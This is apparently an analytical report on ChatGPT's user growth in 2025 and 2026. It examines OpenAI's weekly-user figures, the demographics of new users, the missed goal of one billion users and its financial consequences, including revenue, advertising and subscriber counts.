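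Turley's post of 4 August is harder to reconcile with a total of 800 million in April. He wrote that ChatGPT was on track to reach 700 million weekly users that week, up from 500 million at the end of March. If it had been at 800 million in April, it must have lost more than 100 million users by the summer, and Turley would have been celebrating a number that ChatGPT had passed months before. Altman then presented 800 million as the current total at DevDay in October, and Willison (2025) reported the figure from the event in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*.

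Growing from 500 million users on 31 March to 800 million on 11 April would also have been close to impossible, because it means adding 300 million people in 11 days. Even at a million sign-ups an hour, a rate Altman thought remarkable enough to announce, that would take twelve and a half days nonstop, and every new account would have to belong to someone who wasn't already a user.

An outside estimate supports the same conclusion. Google told an American court that ChatGPT had roughly 600 million *monthly* users in March 2025, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Has 350 Million Monthly Users, Reveals Court Hearing* (2025). To reach 800 million weekly users in April, ChatGPT's monthly total would have had to grow by at least a third in one month. Google's estimate may well be too low, since it would mean that more than 80% of monthly users came back every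 week, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own numbers.

Linear interpolation between the company's March and August figures gives an estimate of about 517 million weekly ChatGPT users on the day of the interview. The true number was probably somewhat higher because of the rush to use the image generator.

Altman may have been rounding up when he said 10%, since 500 million is about 6% of the world's population. Or he may have been thinking of monthly users. If weekly users were still 57% of monthly users, as in summer 2024, 500 million weekly users would correspond to about 880 million monthly users, or nearly 11% of the world's population. His figure would then be roughly right, and his mistake would be calling it weekly.

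Fortune had published another incorrect figure of 800 million users five months earlier. In an article on search, Confino multiplied 200 million weekly users by four to get "roughly 800 million a month", more than twice the internal figure for that summer.

The April error distorts any chart that includes it. ChatGPT appears to gain more than 240 million users a month between 20 February and 11 April 2025 and then none until October, although it was actually adding about 48 million a month.

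### Cheaper plans and the last 100 million

ChatGPT Go, the low-cost plan, went on sale in India in August 2025, shortly after Turley's post. Weekly users then rose from about 700 million to more than 800 million by 6 October. Go may have contributed to this growth, though the timing alone does not establish that.

Go is a paid plan, however, and ChatGPT was already free in India, so a weekly user who switches from the free version to Go doesn't add to the weekly count. A cheaper plan can raise that count only indirectly, for example if its higher usage limits keep people who would otherwise have stopped using ChatGPT, or if its advertising attracts people to the free version.

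Paying users remained a small, steady share of the total as ChatGPT grew. The internal documents from 2024 imply that about 5% of weekly users paid. Reuters (2025), citing The Information, reported that about 35 million people had a Plus or Pro subscription in July 2025, again roughly 5% of weekly users. Even if Go had also attracted 35 million subscribers in its first seven weeks, all of them new to ChatGPT, it would explain only about a third of the last 100 million weekly users. Go's actual contribution was probably far smaller.

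There was no measured jump either, as the count grew by about 48 million a month both before and after Go. Even a clear acceleration would have been hard to assign to one cause, because OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-5, in August, and schools reopened in many countries soon after. The lack of acceleration is a little surprising, since the same weeks in 2024 had some of the fastest growth in the table, and 2025 added a new model and a cheaper plan. Rounding could be hiding a modest acceleration, but by OpenAI's figures, percentage growth had already returned to its early 2024 level before it slowed more sharply after October.

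## Who were the new users, and where did they live?

Most people who used ChatGPT in its first months were men. By mid-2025 women were probably a small majority, and user numbers were rising fastest in poorer countries. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from OpenAI.

The main source is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025), the study whose footnote describes how OpenAI counts users. OpenAI's economists wrote it with David Deming, a labour economist at Harvard. It covers the period from the launch to July 2025, when around 10% of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT. By then ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). That is about 26 messages per user per week.

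### How the study worked

To find out what people did with ChatGPT, the researchers drew a random sample of messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025 on the Free, Plus and Pro plans (study quoted in the economics blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not*, 2025). *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes the sample as 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, but OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million conversations, and De Vynck, in *ChatGPT’s most searched*, gives 1.5 million users.

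In a random sample of messages, someone who sends 100 messages a week is 100 times as likely to appear as someone who sends one. Results expressed as a share of messages therefore reflect heavy users more than results from a random sample of people would.

A language model labelled each message by topic and by whether it seemed to be for work, and no researcher read the messages. Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that the team inferred gender by comparing first names with sources such as the US government's yearly ranking of baby names. For the data it later released to the public, OpenAI accepts a name only if more than 95% of people with that name are of one gender. It also adds random noise to the totals, which makes it hard to learn anything about a single message.

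Like OpenAI's later public data, the study excluded users under 18, business accounts and Codex. It also left out products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, as Deming explained in a 2026 podcast.

### Women and older adults

In the first few months after launch, about 80% of weekly users had typically masculine first names. Typically feminine names made up 37% of classifiable names in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025.

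These shares suggest that women made up roughly 55% of the users ChatGPT added between January 2024 and July 2025, if the classified names represent all users. ChatGPT had perhaps 120 million weekly users in January 2024, assuming it was growing at that period's average of 10 million a month. About 44 million of them would have been women, compared with 364 million of the 700 million in July 2025. Women would therefore account for about 320 million of the 580 million added users.

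In OpenAI's 2025 recorded talk *How People Really Use ChatGPT*, Deming suggested that such gaps have to close once a product reaches 10% of the world's population. But a gap could remain at that level, since 15% of men and 5% of women would also average 10%. His other explanation is better. The first users were often technical people who wanted help with code, and use later broadened to writing and everyday advice, which people with feminine names ask for relatively often. However, use may have broadened partly because more women joined.

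The change did not happen everywhere. In data released in June 2026, OpenAI listed Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia among the countries where people with feminine names were furthest ahead in messages sent. People with masculine names were furthest ahead in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali.

An independent study shows a similar contrast between two of these countries. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete chat histories. Women made up 55% of the Brazilian participants and 24% of the Pakistani ones. All the study's participants came from a website for paid online tasks, so the difference may reflect who uses that site.

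Among users who had given their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages. They were probably a smaller share of the users. If each of them sent twice as many messages as an older user, they would have been only 30% of the users.

Surveys avoid this problem because they count people. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports the percentage of American adults who say they have used ChatGPT.

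| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 23% | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). The share of adults under 30 who had used ChatGPT rose by only three percentage points from the year before, while the share among those aged 30 to 49 rose by fourteen. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of American adults, so they contributed less than a tenth of the overall increase. The comparison with 2025 is slightly uncertain because Pew changed its question in 2026 to also ask about other chatbots.

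OpenAI's data show the same shift toward older users. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent most of the messages, but those over 35 were gaining share. *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that their share rose in almost every country in the year to August, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia.

### Fast growth and large numbers

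By May 2025, ChatGPT's user numbers were growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says 70% of ChatGPT Use is Non-Work Related* described this as "adoption rates" more than four times as high in the poorest countries. That would mean a far larger share of people used ChatGPT in poor countries than in rich ones, which the study behind the figure did not find.

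Two invented countries of 100 million people each show the difference.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users at the start | 20 million | 1 million |
| Weekly users a year later | 24 million | 1.8 million |
| Growth rate | 20% | 80% |
| Users added | 4 million | 0.8 million |
| Share of all users added | 83% | 17% |
| Share of the population using it | 24% | 1.8% |

The poor country grows four times as fast but supplies only a sixth of the new users. A country's share of new users is its share of existing users multiplied by its growth rate and divided by the overall growth rate. For the poor country, that is 4.8% × 80% ÷ 22.9%, or about 17%. If both growth rates stayed the same, the poor country would take more than seven years to catch up in total users.

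OpenAI's June 2026 release has the same limitation, because its charts show only relative growth. Weekly users had grown fastest since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure based on income, education and life expectancy. But Africa could have the fastest growth and still account for only a small part of the first billion users.

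Rankings are no better for this purpose. OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person, and between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Haiti rose from 91st to 82nd and Japan from 43rd to 35th. A country can climb nine places with very few additional messages if the countries just above it send only slightly more per person, and a country near the top has little room to climb.

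*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an independent OECD analysis of web traffic in some countries, estimates the share of each population that visits ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In 2025 the share more than doubled in Japan and Türkiye. In Singapore, which already had the highest use per person, it rose from 36% to 63%, the largest increase in percentage points. Some rich countries were therefore still adding many chatbot users that year, though ChatGPT's growth may have differed in others by the end of the year.

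### India and the United States

India is the clearest example of fast growth combined with a large number of users. OpenAI said in February 2026 that India had more than 100 million weekly users, second only to the United States. On 4 November, Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, said India had moved into first place, according to DoNews. He said its user numbers had doubled since January but gave no new total.

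If India had about 100 million weekly users in January, it had about 200 million by November, or one in six users worldwide. It would also account for about 100 million of the roughly 300 million users ChatGPT added between the announcements of 900 million and 1.2 billion. That is about a third, but because of rounding in the two worldwide totals alone, the share could be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

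Singh attributed the growth to people finding "relevance and deep use cases", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). Price may also have helped. From 4 November 2025, two months before the period he described, OpenAI offered Indians who signed up a free year of the Go plan. The basic version was already free, but the offer gave people a new reason to open an account.

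Pew's survey provides a check on OpenAI's count of American users. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so Pew's 44% means about 117 million of them had used ChatGPT by February 2026. OpenAI ranked the United States ahead of India that month, which puts the American weekly count above 100 million. Both numbers can be right only if most people who had ever used ChatGPT used it every week, or if teenagers and people counted more than once made up a substantial part of OpenAI's total. The second seems quite likely, since Pew surveyed only adults and OpenAI's method can count one person several times.

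### Languages and missing countries

By June 2026 more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English. OpenAI classified each user by the language they used for the largest share of their messages. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were the most common after English.

Hindi was not among those three, although India was close to becoming the largest market. Many Indian users probably write to ChatGPT in English, so the language people use does not reliably show where they live. Singh said that English is not the main language for most of India, and that OpenAI was now focusing on Hindi and regional languages, voice features and cheaper Android phones. India may therefore have many potential users beyond its English speakers.

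Among languages with at least a million active users, OpenAI found that Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. Those shares may still be small, since a language's share could grow tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, and account for only one user in a thousand.

OpenAI's regional figures leave out countries where ChatGPT does not operate, and its list of supported countries has long omitted China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The figures for Asia therefore exclude China, which has about a sixth of the world's population.

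Some people there use ChatGPT anyway, through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server in another country. OpenAI infers location from internet addresses and warns that this can be wrong for VPN users. Someone in Shanghai who connects through a server in Singapore may therefore count as a user in Singapore. This could inflate the figures for small countries with many VPN servers, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of the effect.

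### More users or more messages per user?

Between December 2024 and July 2025, both the number of users and the number of messages per user rose. If each user had kept sending the same number of messages, the daily total would have grown from one billion to 2.3 billion, instead of the 2.6 billion in the study. The increase in users therefore accounts for more than 80% of the additional messages. That share falls to about two thirds using OpenAI's early August figure of three billion daily messages, which may cover more plans.

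This calculation probably understates how much established users increased their use, because newcomers can pull the average down. Suppose 100 people each send four messages a day. A year later they each send six, and 300 newcomers each send three. The average has fallen from 4 to 3.75, even though every established user sends 50% more. Established users account for 200 of the 1,100 additional messages.

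Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up. Use rose over time in every group, and the earliest users still used ChatGPT the most. Messages therefore grew both because new people signed up and because existing users sent more, though new sign-ups probably contributed more of the growth.

But a cohort's line could rise for other reasons. If the average covers only people who were active in a given week, it goes up when light users leave, even if nobody sends more messages. Product changes also affect all cohorts at once. The blog post links a jump around March and April 2025 to a new model, o3, but ChatGPT's popular image generator came out at about the same time.

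The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work also rose, from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. People who joined later sent a slightly higher share of personal messages, but the differences between cohorts were small, so most of the change must have come from people who already used ChatGPT. Some of it may have been an effect of the sample, because when an employer buys business accounts, its staff's work messages leave the consumer data but their personal messages remain.

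The donated chat histories, which are independent of OpenAI's sample, also suggest that most use was unrelated to work. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each of the four countries, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found about as much coursework as paid work. If coursework and paid work split the remainder evenly, about 80% of conversations had nothing to do with a job. That share is probably higher than among users in general, because the participants included many students and few office workers.

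Work use also varied with age. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, it made up about 23% of messages from users under 26 and a higher share among older users, except those aged 66 and over, for whom it was 16%. Most people in the oldest group have presumably retired.

By autumn 2026, practical advice was the largest category of requests, at 28.1%, and writing had fallen to 21% from 34% in July 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Coding help had fallen to 4.6%. Some of those requests may have moved to OpenAI's separate coding tool.

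### Six months after signing up

OpenAI's June 2026 release includes a more direct measure of how use changes over time. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The company sampled 0.1% of accounts opened between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026. It compared each user's messages in the latest 28 days with those in their first 28 days, excluding anyone who sent none in that first period.

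Five invented accounts show what that exclusion does.

| Account | Messages in first 28 days | Messages in 28 days, six months on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 90 |
| C | 30 | 20 |
| D, never used | 0 | 0 |
| E, late starter | 0 | 30 |

OpenAI's rule keeps only A, B and C, whose combined messages rise from 100 to 150, or by 50%. Adding D would not change that percentage, and adding E would raise it to 80%. The rule therefore doesn't exaggerate the growth in total messages, and may understate it. But it makes people who sign up look more active than they are, because the three remaining accounts send an average of 50 messages in the later period, compared with 36 for all five. The 50% increase describes people who started using ChatGPT soon after they signed up, and doesn't measure how many sign-ups became regular users.

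How OpenAI counted people who quit matters more. It does not list them among its exclusions. If they remain in the sample with zero messages, those who stayed must have increased their use by well over 50% to make up for them. If the average covers only people who were still active, much of the increase could come from light users leaving.

The result also depends on how the average is calculated. A's messages quadruple, B's rise by half and C's fall by a third, so the average of their individual changes is a 106% increase, about twice the increase in their combined total. OpenAI's description of the chart fits either method. The choice could matter a great deal because use is very uneven. In the donated histories, the average participant had 162 conversations, but half had 60 or fewer and a quarter had 15 or fewer.

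The six-month result also covers only accounts opened by the end of November 2025, because the data end on 31 May 2026. Those accounts were opened during about a quarter of the sign-up period, and the people who opened them may have differed from those who joined later.

The doubling in the kinds of task users tried is weaker evidence of deeper use. OpenAI sorted messages into 53 categories and counted every category a user had ever tried, so the number could never fall. Someone who tried four kinds of task in the first month, four more in the second and then stopped would still be counted as having doubled their range of tasks.

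## When had OpenAI expected one billion users, and why did the delay matter?

OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to press reports of its internal plans. OpenAI does not appear to have published the target. ChatGPT reached it around the end of July 2026, about seven months late. In April 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had missed both this target and revenue targets, and shares in several of OpenAI's business partners fell sharply the next day.

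### Where the target comes from

OpenAI was aiming for "1 billion users over the coming year", according to Today in the Markets' copy of a Financial Times article, *OpenAI targets 1bn users in next phase of growth*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hopes Apple Partnership Can Mark 1 Billion Users* dates the Financial Times report to 30 November 2024, when ChatGPT's latest public figure was 250 million weekly users. OpenAI was counting on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for the user), its own search engine, and a partnership that put ChatGPT into Apple's devices. Friar, the finance chief, told the newspaper she hoped OpenAI could serve "billions of consumers", but she gave no deadline in that quote.

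The sentence about the goal doesn't specify weekly or monthly users. GZERO Media's *Can OpenAI reach 1 billion users?* described it as quadrupling the 250 million weekly users, which treats it as a weekly goal. A monthly goal would have been much easier to reach. If weekly users were still 57% of monthly users, as in summer 2024, a billion monthly users would have meant 570 million weekly ones, and ChatGPT passed that number around mid-May 2025. Reaching a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 required adding an average of 58 million a month for 13 months, nearly twice the pace of autumn 2024.

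On 27 April 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed an internal target of one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's summary in Business Standard, *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026). The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

On 28 July, The Information gave the same deadline and put the delay at seven months. Its reporters did not say whether their internal information included the old goal or only the new count. They variously described the goal as a target, something the company was "hoping" for, and something it had "originally expected".

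A company may base its budget on a projection, but it may set a stretch target deliberately high to push its staff, so missing a stretch target would be much less worrying. In *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Roytburg, 2026), Munster, an analyst at Deepwater Asset Management, said the Journal had not made clear which of the two OpenAI missed, or by how much.

The news agency AFP gave a different deadline. In a story CTV News carried about OpenAI's July announcement, AFP wrote that OpenAI had expected the milestone "earlier this year", meaning 2026.

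| Report | Date | Goal as reported | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 30 November 2024 | One billion users "over the coming year" | Article that quotes Friar |
| Wall Street Journal | 27 April 2026 | One billion weekly users by the end of 2025 | People familiar with the matter |
| The Information | 28 July 2026 | One billion weekly users by the end of 2025 | Information shared inside OpenAI |
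| AFP | About 31 July 2026 | The milestone "earlier this year" | "Several U.S. media outlets" |

The end of 2025 is the better-sourced deadline. Two newsrooms reported it from their own sources, and it fits what the Financial Times wrote a year before the deadline. AFP relied on other outlets, which it didn't name. OpenAI may have set a new date in early 2026 after missing the old one, in which case both versions would be right, but AFP's wording is more likely a loose summary.

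Many other outlets reported the missed target in April, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets* (2026) and Quartz (2026) all summarised the Wall Street Journal's report and add no independent evidence.

### How far ChatGPT fell short

OpenAI published its first user count after the deadline on 27 February 2026, when it announced $110 billion of new investment. *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, and separately listed more than nine million paying business users. ChatGPT was therefore still short of a billion users two months after the deadline.

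In October 2025 the target still looked possible. On 6 October, 86 days before the end of the year, Altman announced that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Adding the last 200 million by year-end required growth of about 71 million a month. At the August-to-October pace of about 48 million a month, ChatGPT would have ended the year with roughly 940 million and reached a billion around 9 February.

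Growth then slowed by more than half.

| Period | Users added, from the round numbers | Added per month | Range that rounding allows, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August to 6 October 2025 | 100 million | 48 million | 48 to 97 million |
| 6 October 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 100 million | 21 million | 0 to 42 million |
| 27 February to 31 July 2026 | 100 million | 20 million | 0 to 20 million |

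The ranges in the last column assume that "more than 800 million" and "more than 900 million" could each understate the count by up to 100 million. They treat the figures for August 2025 and July 2026 as nearly exact, because Turley and The Information each described a count that was about to reach the round number. The last row also assumes that OpenAI's July announcement, which gave no time period, referred to weekly users.

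For the two later periods, the possible error is as large as the estimate. Combining the periods gives a more reliable estimate because it doesn't depend on the uncertain February figure. In the 9.8 months from 6 October to 31 July, ChatGPT added 100 million to 200 million weekly users, or 10 to 20 million a month. Even the top of that range is less than half the lowest possible pace for August to October, so rounding cannot explain the slowdown.

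The projection of 940 million weekly users for the end of 2025 is the lowest consistent with the rounded figures. If ChatGPT actually had 827 million on 6 October, it had grown by 61 million a month since August, and at that pace it would have reached a billion on 31 December. OpenAI may therefore have been on course when Altman spoke. If it wasn't, continuing at the old pace would have made it about six weeks late, and slower growth after October caused the rest of the seven-month delay.

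If ChatGPT had added a steady 21 million weekly users a month, it would have had about 860 million at the end of 2025. The press report of "nearly 900 million" users in mid-December suggests that the number was slightly higher and that growth slowed later. For example, if ChatGPT had 880 million weekly users on 15 December and exactly 900 million on 27 February, it added about 35 million a month before mid-December and only 8 million a month after. Either way, it probably missed the target by 100 million to 140 million users. Its user count still grew to almost three and a half times its starting level in 13 months, compared with the planned four times.

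PPC Land (2026) rightly called the rise from 700 million users in August to 900 million in February substantial. Growth averaged about 29 million users a month, but that figure obscures the change of pace because it combines two months of fast growth with nearly five slow ones.

OpenAI's own description of the period was also compatible with a slowdown. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, a post looking back on 2023 to 2025, the company wrote that its weekly and daily user figures "continue to produce all-time highs". User figures can keep reaching new highs even as their growth slows.

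### The April report and OpenAI's reply

The Journal also reported that OpenAI had missed its 2025 revenue target for ChatGPT and several monthly revenue targets in early 2026, according to Ynet News' *OpenAI misses growth targets as costs soar ahead of planned IPO*. Bloomberg's summary of the story mentioned competition from Google's Gemini for ChatGPT's audience and from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for programmers and business customers.

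Friar had told colleagues that OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. Board members were questioning Altman's pursuit of still more computing power, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Data Center Plans in Question After Revenue Miss*. Capital Brief's *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors* quotes the Journal's report that Friar and other executives wanted to control costs, "at times putting them at odds with their CEO".

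The concern arose because OpenAI planned to spend far more than it was earning. It planned to spend as much as $600 billion on computing by 2030, down from an earlier figure of $1.4 trillion. Spread evenly from spring 2026 to the end of 2030, that is nearly $130 billion a year. The company's annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $25 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. OpenAI was aiming for revenue of $280 billion in 2030, which required growth of more than 80% a year for four years.

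Munster said that the size of OpenAI's computing contracts depends on its growth rate. If so, slower growth would reduce OpenAI's computing bill as well as its revenue. The smaller bill would help OpenAI but hurt the companies expecting the money, whose shares fell on 28 April.

Oracle, which had signed a five-year, $300 billion computing deal with OpenAI, fell by between 5% and 8%, depending on when each outlet checked the price. CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips, was down 4.6% at 15:25 British time, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *US chip stocks slump on report OpenAI missed revenue targets*, and more than 7% in other reports. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and OpenAI's largest investor, lost nearly 10% in Tokyo. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large American companies, dropped about 1.5%, according to Estrada (2026) in *OpenAI is ‘strongly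 positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*.

These falls don't show how much investors cared about the number of users, because the Journal had reported missed user targets, missed revenue targets and doubts about paying suppliers at the same time. The doubts about payment matter most directly to Oracle and CoreWeave.

Some analysts thought the market had overreacted. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush told Estrada that OpenAI was "strongly positioned" and that he would buy Oracle shares. Munster believed the Journal's story but thought investors were reading too much into it, since the business was probably still doubling every year. His firm owns a stake in OpenAI, which gives it a reason to be optimistic.

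OpenAI rejected the story in two statements. The company told Bloomberg that it was "prime clickbait", that its consumer and business operations were "firing on all cylinders" and that the mood inside was "incredibly positive". Altman and Friar issued a joint statement that began "This is ridiculous" and continued that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

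The joint statement concerned the supposed split over spending. Neither statement, as quoted in the press, gave a user count or denied that the target had existed. The Next Web similarly criticized them for not rebutting the Journal's specific claims. The target depends on unnamed sources, but the shortfall is hard to dispute because OpenAI's own February figure was 900 million.

OpenAI's press account suggested other ways to judge the company. It agreed with a research firm that had criticised the Journal for overlooking newer products, and listed what it called the "real leading indicators". These included growth at Codex, OpenAI's business products and its researchers. The account called ChatGPT "the only consumer app that matters" but didn't say how many users it had.

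### The planned share sale

The timing was awkward because OpenAI was preparing an initial public offering (IPO). In April it expected to list as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, at a valuation of about $1 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $852 billion in March. At either valuation, investors in a company with $25 billion of annualised revenue are paying mostly for future growth, and the user count was one of the few growth measures OpenAI published regularly.

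OpenAI filed its confidential draft prospectus in June, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was considering a delay to hold out for the trillion-dollar valuation. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 for a different reason, saying in an interview that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (quoted in Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

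By December OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Friar had reportedly preferred 2027 all along because she doubted the company's financial controls were ready. None of these accounts attributes the IPO delay to the missed user target, though slower growth may have made the trillion-dollar valuation harder to get in the summer.

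More users didn't guarantee a higher valuation later, either. In September, the month OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users, it was seeking $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had hoped, and it lowered its goals to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early November, it had reportedly raised $11 billion of that (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

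### How much revenue the missing users would have brought in

Most users pay nothing, so a larger user count raises revenue only indirectly, through free users who later subscribe and, since February 2026, through advertising. OpenAI earns the rest of its revenue from business contracts and developers who pay to build its models into their own products.

OpenAI describes a cycle in which more computing power leads to better models, better models attract more users, users bring in revenue, and the revenue pays for more computing power. If it works that way, a shortfall in users eventually reduces the money for new models.

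The shortfall may have cost OpenAI roughly $1.9 billion a year in subscriptions, or about 8% of its revenue in spring 2026. In February, about 5.6% of weekly users had a consumer subscription (50 million out of 900 million). If ChatGPT ended 2025 with 140 million fewer users than planned, and the same share of them would have subscribed, OpenAI was missing about 7.8 million subscribers. The estimate assumes each would have paid $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT Plus.

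That is probably too high. Go costs less than Plus, and ChatGPT was growing fastest in poorer countries, where fewer people can afford a subscription. Two billion dollars is small next to planned spending of nearly $130 billion a year. Friar's reported worry makes more sense as a response to the missed revenue targets than to the shortfall in users.

Keeping subscribers also matters. The Journal reported that OpenAI had trouble with churn, the rate at which existing subscribers leave. Yet in February OpenAI had announced that January and February would be its best months ever for new subscribers. Both can be true. If a service with 50 million subscribers loses 6% of them in a month, it needs three million new ones just to stay level, and a record four million would leave it with a net gain of only one million. (The 6% is invented, as OpenAI doesn't publish its churn rate.)

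OpenAI could also earn more from the subscribers it already had. In 2024 it planned to raise the price of Plus from $20 to $44 within five years, according to internal documents reported by The New York Times and quoted by Willison. That increase would more than double the revenue from each Plus subscriber who stayed.

Revenue rose much faster than the number of users in 2026. Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, puts OpenAI's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, and its annualised revenue at $40 billion in July. The July figure was about 60% higher than in the spring, while weekly users had grown by at most 11% since February.

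Businesses supplied much of the revenue growth. Friar said in September that revenue from business customers had grown 32% between June and July, while total annualised revenue had grown 20%. If businesses accounted for half of revenue in June, revenue from other sources grew by about 8% over the same period. ChatGPT's weekly users were growing by about 2% a month at the time, so even this revenue would have grown faster than the number of users.

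Sacra also lists revenue of $50 billion for 2026. This must be another annualised figure, because OpenAI took in $12.4 billion in the first half and would have needed nearly $38 billion in the second to reach that total.

### Advertising

Advertising is the part of OpenAI's business that depends most directly on the number of ChatGPT users, since every free user is a possible viewer. Annualised advertising revenue passed $100 million within six weeks of the ads' launch, according to The Next Web. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that it had reached $1 billion. By then, advertisers could reach users in more than 40 countries.

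That comes to about $1 per year for each of just over a billion weekly users. Each Plus subscriber pays as much as advertising brings in from 240 average users. The average includes people who see no advertisements because of their plan or where they live, so the figure for those who do see them is higher.

OpenAI expects far more from advertising. The Next Web cites projections of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030. The 2026 projection looks out of reach. Even if advertisements had earned the August rate of $83 million a month from their first day, they would have brought in about $550 million by the end of that month. They would then have to bring in nearly $490 million a month for the last four months of the year.

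For 2030, revenue per user matters more than the number of users. Even if ChatGPT doubled its audience to two billion weekly users by then, reaching $100 billion in revenue would require $50 from each user, about fifty times the August 2026 level.

### Why 100 million subscribers is not double 50 million

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying subscribers and 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Cailian Press report in Eastmoney's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026). The number of paying subscribers appears to have doubled in nine months, from 50 million in February.

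However, the December total includes businesses and February's does not, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* and Kowalski (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*. Adding February's nine million business users to its 50 million consumers gives a starting point of 59 million and growth of about 70%. By this measure, the paying share of weekly users rose from about one in fifteen to one in twelve.

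Even that comparison is approximate, because all three subscriber figures are minimums and OpenAI may not have counted businesses the same way both times. In February it counted "paying business users", meaning individual people. Kowalski's headline refers to paid *plans*, so a company with one plan and 500 employees could count as one or as 500.

OpenAI hasn't said how the December total splits between consumers and businesses, or whether it includes education accounts. Consumer subscriptions could therefore have grown strongly or fairly modestly. The table uses a total of exactly 100 million and three possible numbers of business users.

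| Business users in December | Consumer subscribers | Consumer growth since February |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million (unchanged) | 91 million | 82% |
| 18 million (doubled) | 82 million | 64% |
| 36 million (quadrupled) | 64 million | 28% |

The last row is plausible because the number of paying business users had already quadrupled between September 2025 and spring 2026, according to The Next Web. If it quadrupled again by December, then consumer subscriptions grew by 28% while weekly users grew by about a third, so the share of users with a consumer subscription fell slightly.

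## What held growth back in late 2025 and early 2026?

ChatGPT kept gaining users after October 2025, but at less than half its earlier pace, and it ended the year at least 100 million weekly users short of OpenAI's goal. Possible explanations include rival chatbots, a disappointing new model, cancelled subscriptions, a political backlash, a shrinking pool of potential new users and a shortage of computing power. Some of these began too late to explain the missed goal, and others were too small.

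### When the slowdown began

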